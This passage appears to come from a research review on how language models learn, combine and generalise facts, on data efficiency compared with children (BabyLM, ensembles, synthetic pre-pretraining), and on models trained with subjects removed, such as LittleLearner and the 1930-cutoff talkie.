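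These results suggest that a model's ability to combine facts about a subject depends partly on how its earlier training organised that subject. A restricted system might learn from a few stray passages to repeat some facts about people without forming a representation it could use to make new inferences. If so, testing its recall of those facts could overestimate what it can infer from them.

Models seem better able to use facts that their training text states in varied ways. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorised invented biographies with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people. Unless the biographies had appeared in varied forms during pretraining, the models could answer almost no questions about the other half, even after seeing each person 1,350 times. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction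 in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related condition for a very simple network. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the ways the original text expressed them, or the model may be unable to retrieve the rest.

### How pretraining makes new facts usable

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give a more detailed account of what happens when a model does use a new fact. Suppose it learns during fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and then has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In their account, three groups of components have to work together:

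- Upstream components recognise John Doe in the prompt and pass this on in a form that can retrieve the new fact.
- Informative components hold the new fact in their changed weights and turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo".
- Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

Fine-tuning only needs to change the informative components, since the others already exist. The model can therefore infer consequences of a new fact that do not appear in the training data, but only if the fact is stored where the existing components can use it.

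The researchers tested this on OLMo-7b, an open model, using two datasets. In one, the new fact was needed at the start of the inference, as with John Doe's city. In the other, it was needed at the end. For example, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The researchers fine-tuned the model while keeping some of its layers fixed. The table gives the average rank of the correct completion among the options, where 0 means the model ranked it first. Without fine-tuning, the average was above 9.

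| Layers kept fixed | New fact needed at the start | New fact needed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in all these cases. With the first 24 layers fixed, it could still state where John Doe lived but could hardly use this to work out a language. The model can use facts stored in the early layers for a later step, but it retrieves those in the late layers only in time to give them as the final answer. Ordinary fine-tuning stores facts in both places.

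Feng and colleagues also propose an explanation for how the upstream and downstream components arise. During pretraining, a model is sometimes trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. It can memorise the consequence separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If it learns to derive it, the same mechanism will work for other facts of that kind. The model should learn to do this only if the fact comes before its consequence in training.

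To test this prediction, the researchers made up a new kind of consequence by assigning an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both kinds of sentence for 80 names, varying the order, then fine-tuned them on "dax" sentences about new names and checked whether they could complete the matching "wug" sentences. Models trained on the "dax" sentences first, or on both kinds mixed together, did far better than a model trained on all the "wug" sentences first, although all had learned the 80 examples equally well. The model trained on "wug" sentences first still improved slightly on the new names, which the account doesn't explain.

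In a further test, they isolated the change in weights that came from learning the consequences and added it to a model that had learned different "dax" facts. The average rank of the consequences of those facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13, but only to 8.38 when the added change came from a model that had never learned the underlying facts. The added change therefore contained a way of getting from a city to an animal, as well as some memorised sentences.

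On this account, a model can learn a new fact about an unfamiliar subject and still fail to infer what follows from it, because it hasn't been trained on inferences of that kind. But the mechanism for making them can develop quickly, since 80 examples were enough here. The test was also easier than it may seem, because the new names used the same cities as the old ones, and the model had already been trained on which animal went with each city. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, by contrast, every question required a link that the model had learned only as a separate fact, and 450 worked examples didn't help.

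### The same process produces false conclusions

The mechanism that lets a model infer a fact's consequences can also lead it to infer things that don't follow. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and their co-authors tested this with fictional people. The training data gave one fact about everyone, such as the city where they lived, and a second fact about a fifth of them, such as the language they spoke. The models then had to supply the second fact for everyone else.

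The two facts had a real connection in only one dataset, which paired each city with the language people there speak. One of the others paired each city with the wrong language, and the rest linked countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to music. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten options. As before, 0 is best, and random guessing would average 4.5.

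| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models did best with the real connection, where prior knowledge supported the answer, but they usually learned the arbitrary ones too. They needed both facts for as few as four people in each group. If those people all lived in a certain country and programmed in Java, the models would conclude that Raul, who lived in the same country, also programmed in Java.

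"Hallucination" is a harsh word for this. If the only four people you know about in a country all use Java, Java is a sensible guess for the fifth. Mehri and Schütze make the related point that much of a language model's usefulness comes from conclusions that are likely but not guaranteed. The models in this experiment made a reasonable inference from data that researchers had deliberately made misleading. But a real dataset can be misleading in the same way by accident, and the model may then state its guess as a fact.

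The paper also explains mathematically why so few examples are enough. It reduces the problem to a very small network whose knowledge is a table of scores, with a column for each person and a row for each possible answer. A simplified version with two people looks like this:

| | Ann | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| Programs in Java | 1 | ? |

Training fixes three of the entries, but the last one can take any value and still fit the data. Its value therefore depends on the training method. Training that adjusts the table directly favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 if the missing entry is 0 and 4 if it is 1, so the entry stays at 0 and the network draws no conclusion about Raul.

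Real language models don't store this table directly. They build it by multiplying two other matrices, and training adjusts those. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training then favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be low when the columns repeat the same pattern. In this example,

nuclear norm = √5 ≈ 2.24 if the missing entry is 0, and 2 if it is 1.

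The network therefore fills in a 1, predicting that Raul programs in Java. Both versions of the network can represent the same tables, and both fit the training data perfectly. In the paper's experiment with 80 people in 20 groups, where only one person in each group had both facts, the version with two matrices got every missing answer right, while the other showed no benefit.

The theory also gives a minimum for how strongly the network favours the expected answer. If trained statements have a margin of 1, then the inferred ones have a margin of at least

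√(people with both facts ÷ people with only one),

up to a maximum of 1. With a fifth of the people in the first category and four fifths in the second, this is √(1/4) = 0.5. The formula contains nothing about whether one fact causes the other, so the network extends a coincidence as readily as a real connection.

This process completes a pattern among items that already have a row or column in the table. It could recover a deleted link between two familiar things, but it couldn't add a row for something the model has never represented. The proof covers a single-layer network, and a large model may be able to form new categories in other ways.

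### Learning from a prompt and learning from training

Most of these failures disappear or shrink when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compared learning from training with learning from the prompt more systematically. They built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with invented words for everything, so "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short documents, then either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents or put a large sample of them in its prompt.

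The model did better with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, particularly on reversed facts and on conclusions that combined two statements. But fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here, unlike in the experiment with celebrities, probably because the facts supported each other. A model that has read "birds include eagles" might also have read that eagles have wings, which is further evidence that eagles are birds. Facts in real text about a subject are usually connected in this way, so the celebrity experiment may exaggerate how badly models reverse ordinary facts.

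The hardest questions were about categories that the documents described only by naming the larger category each belonged to. For example, if the documents say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are warm-blooded, the model should conclude that gruds are warm-blooded. The model did poorly on these questions after fine-tuning, and putting the documents in its prompt helped very little. This is probably the study's most relevant result for subjects that the training data mentions only in passing.

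The researchers also improved fine-tuning by putting the training documents in the model's prompt, having it write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and adding these to the training data. This made fine-tuning about as good as prompting, and often better. The model writes out its reasoning before fine-tuning instead of when it answers, and a developer could still read that reasoning in the added training data.

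Fine-tuning a model on documents sometimes works better than putting them in its prompt, as it did for GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*. Its tasks required combining hundreds of noisy observations, while those of Lampinen and colleagues mostly required using one or two exact statements. Fine-tuning may be better suited to the first kind of task and prompting to the second, though the two studies also used different models.

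Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that many earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting were unfair, for example because they gave the two methods different amounts of data or trained for too short a time. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from an artificial language with a known grammar, and tested whether the models found new grammatical strings more probable than strings with small errors. Fine-tuning usually did better on the language in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. Prompting results also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the task tested pattern recognition rather than the ability to combine facts.

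### Training the Kalamang grammar into a model

The same comparison matters for the grammar-book experiment, because a model that had to process 100,000 tokens again for every sentence would be expensive to use. Two later methods try to make the book's contents a lasting part of the model.

When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *Cartridges* replaces these stored results with a much smaller set of numbers, which training adjusts while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers tried the obvious method, training these numbers to predict the text of a company's financial report. The model could then recite the report almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of questions about it. Models trained on the biographies had shown the same gap between memorising a text and being able to use it.

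To solve this, the researchers had the model quiz itself. It reads a short passage, writes a question about it and answers with the passage in view. Training then adjusts the small set of numbers until the model makes nearly the same predictions without the passage. On translation from Kalamang into English, ordinary training on these questions and answers gave a chrF score of 24.9, while training the model to match the predictions it made with the passage in view gave 33.5. In another test, using several kinds of opening question instead of one raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0.

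With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could learn from the full source of the grammar, which at 484,000 tokens was too long for its prompt. The trained model scored 11 points higher than the same model with only the first 130,000 tokens in its prompt. That comparison is weak because the prompt left out most of the book. With a hand-picked selection of 60,000 tokens in its prompt, the model did about as well as the trained version.

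*SIEVE* changes the model's weights. It divides a text into small units, such as single rules, and generates questions to which a few of those units apply. The model answers each question with only the relevant units in its prompt, then learns to give the same answer without them. The researchers supplied just three example questions and so call the method sample-efficient, but the model generated up to 16,000 more from the text.

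These are their chrF scores for Qwen3-8B, translating from Kalamang into English without the book in the prompt:

| Training | chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9 |
| Cartridges method | 19.1 |
| SIEVE method | 24.5 |

The Cartridges method may have scored low partly because the model was different. The method reached 33.5 in its developers' own tests. It is unclear how *SIEVE* compares with putting the book in the prompt, because one passage of the paper describes the trained model as matching that result on Kalamang and another describes it as falling short.

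Training had a clearer advantage on a simpler task, in which the model had to calculate the price of a shopping basket using 30 discount rules. After training, it did better without the rules in its prompt than it had with all of them there. Selecting the relevant rules for each training question raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Similarly, in the experiments with grammar rules, models did best when someone had already found the rule that applied.

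Both methods train the model on its own answers, so they depend on how well it can use the text in its prompt. When the researchers repeated the shopping task with Llama 3.1 8B, the model got only 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

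## How much text a model needs when it starts from nothing

The models that learned from grammar books, puzzles and lists of distances had all finished pretraining first. The text they needed therefore includes the pretraining text, which is far more than any person reads or hears.

### What a child hears

Estimates of how much language a child hears differ by a factor of two or more. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a figure of about 13,000 words a day, while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older figure of 30,000. Over twelve years, these come to 57 million and 131 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a range of 24 to 84 million words by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the average person's experience at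 about 350 million words by college age.

DeepSeek's 33 trillion pretraining tokens are roughly 25 trillion words, at the ratio of 1.3 tokens per word in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). That is between 200,000 and a million times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need 2.3 million years to hear them all.

The comparison is rough. A child can see the dog an adult is talking about and can ask questions. The model gets only text, but that text also covers law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, and no twelve-year-old knows all of that.

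Children also seem to get better at learning words as they go. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) modelled parents' reports of the vocabularies of 1,841 young children. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and a child 10% older would have 10% higher odds. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, and at 10.6 a child 10% older has 2.7 times the odds.

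Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed around 1. He suggests that children speed up partly because their memory and processing mature, and partly because the words they already know help them work out new ones. The study can't separate these causes, but if the second is right, prior knowledge makes a large difference within the first three years of life.

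### Training on a child's budget

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on about as much language as a child hears. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and their models may go over the text at most ten times. The standard English corpus contains 29 million words of speech to children, along with children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and Simple English Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

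The models learn a lot of grammar. The main test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a correct sentence ("The keys are on the table") a higher probability than one with a small error ("The keys is on the table"). Guessing would score 50%. As of May 2026, the best English score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

*Reading Without a Reader* measured 80.5% for Pythia-410m, an ordinary small model that had processed about 300 billion tokens. The BabyLM entry reached the same level with less than 0.05% as much text, even if the two studies scored the test slightly differently. So most of the text in an ordinary pretraining corpus isn't needed to learn this kind of grammar. The organisers' review, Wilcox (2025), concludes that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a way that plausibly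 resembles how people learn.

The models do much worse on tests that require more than grammar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten of the leading entries in the 10-million-word track, as they stood on 8 September 2026:

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 67–73 | 50 |
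| Entity tracking | Say where things are after someone moves them | 17–29 | 20 |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 36–41 | 37.5 |

In an entity-tracking test, a text might describe someone moving a key from a drawer to a box, and the model has to identify where the key is now. A model that has only learned that keys are often in drawers will get this wrong. Ten times as much text doesn't solve the problem with world knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 100-million-word track scored 59.54%, compared with 50% for guessing, on a test of whether a model's basic world knowledge responds correctly to context.

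These models can't reliably learn from a prompt, which is their most important weakness when it comes to learning from a grammar book. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues had hoped to replace some fine-tuning tests with prompts, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that in-context learning doesn't robustly emerge with so little data. The paper cites earlier work in which induction heads, the components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and use what followed it, appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

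### What helped, and what the word count leaves out

Many BabyLM entrants have tried presenting easier text first, but other changes have worked better. GPT-BERT, which set the standard in 2024, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track concentrated training on the words its model was worst at predicting. It averaged 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word track, the winner scored 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline.

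The top entry in the 10-million-word track in September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that designed and ran the research itself. It hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. This and related changes raised the overall score only slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25.

Some of the larger gains rely on text beyond the word limit. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a change in how the trained model splits up words, this raised the trained model's score by 11 points and put it first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. The rules also let a larger model give feedback during training. A model trained with this kind of help may read only 100 million words, but it also benefits from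 the far larger amount of text used to train the model helping it, so its score is a poor measure of what 100 million words can teach on their own.

### When text is scarce and computing is not

BabyLM limits the number of passes over the training text, but a company that ran out of new text would have no reason to set such a limit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They gave models only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good they could get with unlimited computing.

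Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but after too many passes the model memorises details and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Making the model larger eventually causes the same problem. The usual protection is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step so that only patterns that keep recurring stay strong. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, and that with this change larger models kept getting better.

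They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model in such an ensemble makes somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them out. Once the total number of parameters was large enough, an ensemble of small models did better than one large model with the same total.

The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, and the data efficiency. A data efficiency of 2 means that the standard method would need twice as much text to reach the same loss.

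| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| One model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

A loss of 3.75 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 43 equally likely tokens (e^3.75). This number, called the perplexity, falls to 24 at a loss of 3.17. The headline figure of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models, while the 3.75 in the last column comes from an actual ensemble of five.

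A single small model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues trained one on the original text mixed with text written by an ensemble of eight models, and it retained 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The better predictions also carried over to other tests, where scores improved by an average of 9% across three benchmarks of science questions and physical common sense.

A successor, *q0* by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), used half as much text and made up to 960 passes over it. It saves a copy of the model every two passes instead of training each model from scratch. After each save, it temporarily makes larger changes to the weights so that the next copy differs. Later copies learn partly from the predictions of the one before, and a final step sets how much each copy's predictions count. *q0* reached a data efficiency of 12.9, which isn't comparable with the figure of 5.17 because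 the baseline was different. An ordinary ensemble had already reached about 10 on the same scale, so the new techniques account for only a small part of the total.

Even the full factor of 12.9 would make little difference to the comparison with children. If it held for the largest models, DeepSeek would need about 2.6 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, which is still some 20,000 times BabyLM's larger limit. Nobody has tested it near that scale. Kim and colleagues predict that their own gains would persist with more text, but their experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens.

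In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report a larger gain for a model that had already been pretrained. They trained Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained with several passes over the text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained with the original method on all 73 billion tokens of the dataset averaged 39.2%, so they report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain comes from correcting weak settings in the original method, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

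### Starting with music or brackets

Another way to reduce the amount of text a model needs is to train it first on something other than language. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried piano music, protein sequences, sentences from artificial grammars, and cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. To predict the next symbol, a model has to detect repetition, nesting or the hidden rule, and these skills might also help with language. The researchers then reset the part of each model that represents individual symbols and trained the model on English, Dutch and Chinese.

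Training first on music, the artificial grammars or the simpler cellular automata lowered the loss on language. In the best cases, the model needed only about 60% as many tokens in total to match one trained on language alone. Its weights also changed less during the language stage, which suggests that they started closer to values that work for language. But even random numbers helped a little. They have no structure to learn, so some of the benefit may come from starting the language stage with better-scaled weights.

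The improvement hardly showed up in tests of linguistic ability. The most promising cellular automata raised scores by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and no material helped by more than two points even on tests of syntax. Starting with English Wikipedia raised scores by a little over one point and lowered the loss far more than any other material did, although English was only one of the three languages.

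*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt some earlier reports of larger gains. The researchers first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training a model on cellular automata before language. When they started the model with smaller random weights for its tokens, both versions improved, but the one trained only on language improved more and the gap closed. With total compute held fixed, models trained only on language always predicted text at least as well, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. A first stage on synthetic data helped only when it was added to the normal training and the model had little text. It helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of language, but the benefit was gone by a billion.

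Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reach a more positive conclusion with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models on sequences of interleaved brackets, such as ( [ ( ] ) ), in which every opening bracket is later closed. This usually raised average scores on general benchmarks by one or two points, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text did almost nothing. The gains lasted through 100 billion tokens of later training. They were accompanied by better retrieval of information from much earlier in the text, but not consistently by better grammar.

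Stern and colleagues looked mainly at loss, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked mainly at benchmarks. Stern and colleagues point out that the other study never varied the starting weights, which had determined the result in their own test. Bracket sequences may still teach a useful skill that barely affects loss, but neither study suggests that they could replace a substantial amount of language.

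### What this means for a model trained on technical data

These results bear on proposals such as Hubinger's to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics. A model trained only on code, equations and measurements, with no ordinary prose, might become good at tracking nested structures and finding earlier parts of a long document. But if someone later gave it a few pages about people, it would have to learn the language as well as the subject, and the experiments suggest that its technical training would reduce that work only a little.

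Of the materials in these experiments, code is the closest to real technical data. When Stern and colleagues used it as a first stage of training, the model predicted ordinary text no better than if the same computing had gone to ordinary text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benefit of starting with brackets nearly vanished when the later training contained no web text, while a thirteenfold increase in mathematics didn't change the benefit. A developer therefore couldn't count on a first stage of abstract patterns that takes little computing to make up for the missing prose.

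But most technical data, such as textbooks and scientific papers, is written in ordinary sentences and explains its terms. A thousand textbooks of 100,000 words each would reach BabyLM's larger word limit, which is enough for a model to learn much of English grammar. To keep a model from learning English, a developer would have to exclude nearly all prose, which would leave the model unable to read instructions. A more realistic technical model would know English well and lack only some subjects. It would need far less new text to learn about one of them than a model starting from nothing.

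### The full cost of a grammar book

The person and the model that translated Kalamang read the same book of about 100,000 tokens and got similar scores. But the person had probably heard and read several hundred million words before opening it, and had an education in reading about languages. The model had probably trained on thousands of times more text than that. The person was therefore far more efficient if everything they had each read or heard is counted, even though the two look equally efficient when only the book is.

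A BabyLM model given the same book would probably learn almost nothing from it, even though it knows a fair amount of English grammar. Induction heads, which are only one part of what a model needs in order to learn from a prompt, appeared after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, equal to 25,000 to 50,000 books of this length.

For someone who already has a pretrained model, 100,000 tokens is still a fair measure of how much text it takes to add Kalamang, because the same pretraining is also used for Kanuri, Xibe and every other task.

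## Models trained on text with whole subjects removed

BabyLM models are trained on little text of any kind, while a restricted system would be trained on plenty of text with a subject missing. Since 2025, researchers have trained several models of roughly this sort. One project removed what American schools teach after about age eleven, another removed everything published after 1930, and a third removed the parts of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each project also trained a comparison model on ordinary web text.

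### An elementary-school education

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on text suited to American elementary school, through Grade 5. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tried to remove every page that used concepts, facts or vocabulary from later grades. This left 88 billion tokens, several hundred times BabyLM's larger limit.

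Having a language model grade all seven billion pages would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers filtered in five stages, with the cheapest first:

1. A word-list filter discards a page if people usually learn more than 5% of its words after the age of 12.
2. A fast classifier, trained on pages that Gemini had graded, discards more.
3. A slower and more accurate classifier checks what is left.
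4. A search for mathematical notation removes pages with algebraic equations, exponents or roots.
5. The last stage removes pages containing words that are much more common in the rejected text than in the accepted text. A page about Darwin Day, for instance, went at this stage.

The filter was designed to remove far more text than necessary. On a test set of graded school texts, it let through none of the harder passages but also rejected about 65% of the elementary-school ones. On a separate collection, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 passages from higher grades. Most of these were harmless, such as simple stories or scraps of web pages, and only three clearly contained something beyond Grade 5 (one mentioned negative temperatures). The researchers also searched the finished corpus for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy", and found them in 0.09% of passages, or about 80,000 passages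 if the average passage is 1,000 tokens long.

Li and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this corpus. Each model has a control with the same architecture, trained by the same method on the same amount of text from unfiltered pages.

The largest LittleLearner writes fluent English and answers simple questions sensibly. It describes gravity as "the force that pulls everything down", while the control's description includes the square of the distance between two objects. On subjects missing from its training, it gives confident nonsense instead of indicating that it lacks the information. It describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces" and E = mc² as, among other things, a famous character from the Star Wars films. Its accuracy on science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* dropped sharply on those beyond the elementary curriculum, while the control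 did about equally well on questions within and beyond it.

### Trying to get past the curriculum

Li and colleagues used MathCAMPS, a set of mathematics problems sorted by school grade, to test whether more parameters, more training or some help in the prompt could let the model go beyond what its training text covered.

Larger models did much better on elementary-school problems and somewhat better on those from Grades 6 and 7, many of which rely on ordinary arithmetic. On Grade 8 problems, all three sizes scored close to zero. The smallest LittleLearner scored higher than its control on elementary problems, perhaps because none of its limited capacity went to algebra or calculus.

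The controls also did poorly on the harder problems. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, LittleLearner solved 1.1% of the problems beyond Grade 5 on the first attempt, while the control solved 4.6%. Changing how the models split up numbers raised these scores to 1.8% and 10.3%. The filter clearly made a difference, but models this small solve few of these problems even when their training text covers them.

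LittleLearner still trailed the control when each model had 1,024 attempts at every Grade 8 problem. It solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the paper's main text, or about two-thirds as many according to its appendix. Either figure may overstate what the model can do, since a model with 1,024 guesses at a number will sometimes get it right by luck. Neither model improved much after about 100 attempts, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that LittleLearner had no hidden ability left to bring out.

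The researchers fine-tuned LittleLearner on elementary-level problems and reading exercises, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its elementary mathematics improved considerably. On mathematics beyond Grade 5, it improved only modestly, while the control improved much more. Using problems from all grades for the reinforcement learning, rather than only elementary ones, made no difference.

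That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues kept adjusting the training set to include only problems that LittleLearner solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This removed the problems it never solved, so it may have practised on few of the harder problems even when its training set was supposed to include them.

The attempts to teach it through the prompt gave these results for the 5-billion-parameter model:

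| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers without solutions | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model imitated the style of the examples, and did badly when that style left out the steps it usually wrote out. Short explanations of the method, such as one that divided 3,432 by 12 step by step, had no effect on its answers.

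It is unclear how much of the missing mathematics the worked examples covered. The paper's appendix describes handwritten solutions only for 43 elementary-school topics, so the model may not have seen a solved Grade 8 problem. The fact that explanations didn't help is better evidence, although a model that fails to use explanations even for elementary problems is generally weak at learning from prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this ability may be less developed at 5 billion parameters than in leading models.

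On the project's website, Li and colleagues summarise their findings as "Elicitation, not acquisition". They conclude that the pretraining filter limits what the model can do, and that the other methods only help it make better use of its abilities within that limit. This fits their results, but they never tried the most obvious way to raise the limit, which is to train the model on a large amount of text about Grade 8 mathematics. The model couldn't work out the missing mathematics for itself or pick it up from a short prompt, but the experiments don't show that it would be slow to learn from a textbook.

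### A language model from 1930

Removing all text written after a certain date takes out many subjects at once and gives researchers a simple way to tell what the model shouldn't know. Evans calls models trained this way "vintage" language models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

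They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on web text. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and work with numbers. The twin did better on knowledge tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead.

The rest of the gap doesn't necessarily come from missing subjects, because the old text is also of much lower quality. It exists only on paper, and scanning software makes many mistakes. The team found that training on ordinary scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The twin is therefore a less closely matched control than LittleLearner's.

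To test how well talkie predicted future events, the team took short descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was under the model. Improbability rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the cutoff had an effect, but it is a rough measure of foresight, since talkie would assign a low probability to a sentence about a satellite launch partly because of the sentence's vocabulary.

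The programming test is a better measure of what talkie can learn about a missing subject, since digital computers didn't exist in 1930. The team gave talkie a few Python programs as examples and asked it to complete others, with 100 attempts at each. It did far worse than the twin. All its correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example.

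In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It produced the same line with a minus sign instead of a plus. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood inverse functions. That may be right, as texts from before 1931 discuss both ciphers and inverse operations. But a model that just copied the line with small random changes could also produce the minus sign within 100 attempts.

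Larger vintage models slowly improved on this test, whereas larger LittleLearners made no progress on Grade 8 mathematics. The difference may come from what remained in the training text. The literature of 1930 contains plenty of algebra and formal logic, so a model could learn most of the ideas behind a one-line program without reading about computers. The elementary-school text contained much less that would help a model work out algebra.

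### How later knowledge got in

An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. According to Levine and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had used a classifier to find documents containing phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. A modern book may have the wrong date in a library catalogue, and a new edition of an old book may have a recent introduction or footnotes. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

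Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can also expose it to knowledge from after its period. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but also used Claude models to judge its answers and write conversations with it. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in the style of a modern list article.

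Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep out modern text more strictly. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and similar modern additions. For conversational training, they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

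They then asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question, even if it got the year wrong:

| Model | Last year of training text | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, 13 billion parameters | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
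| GPT-1900, 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

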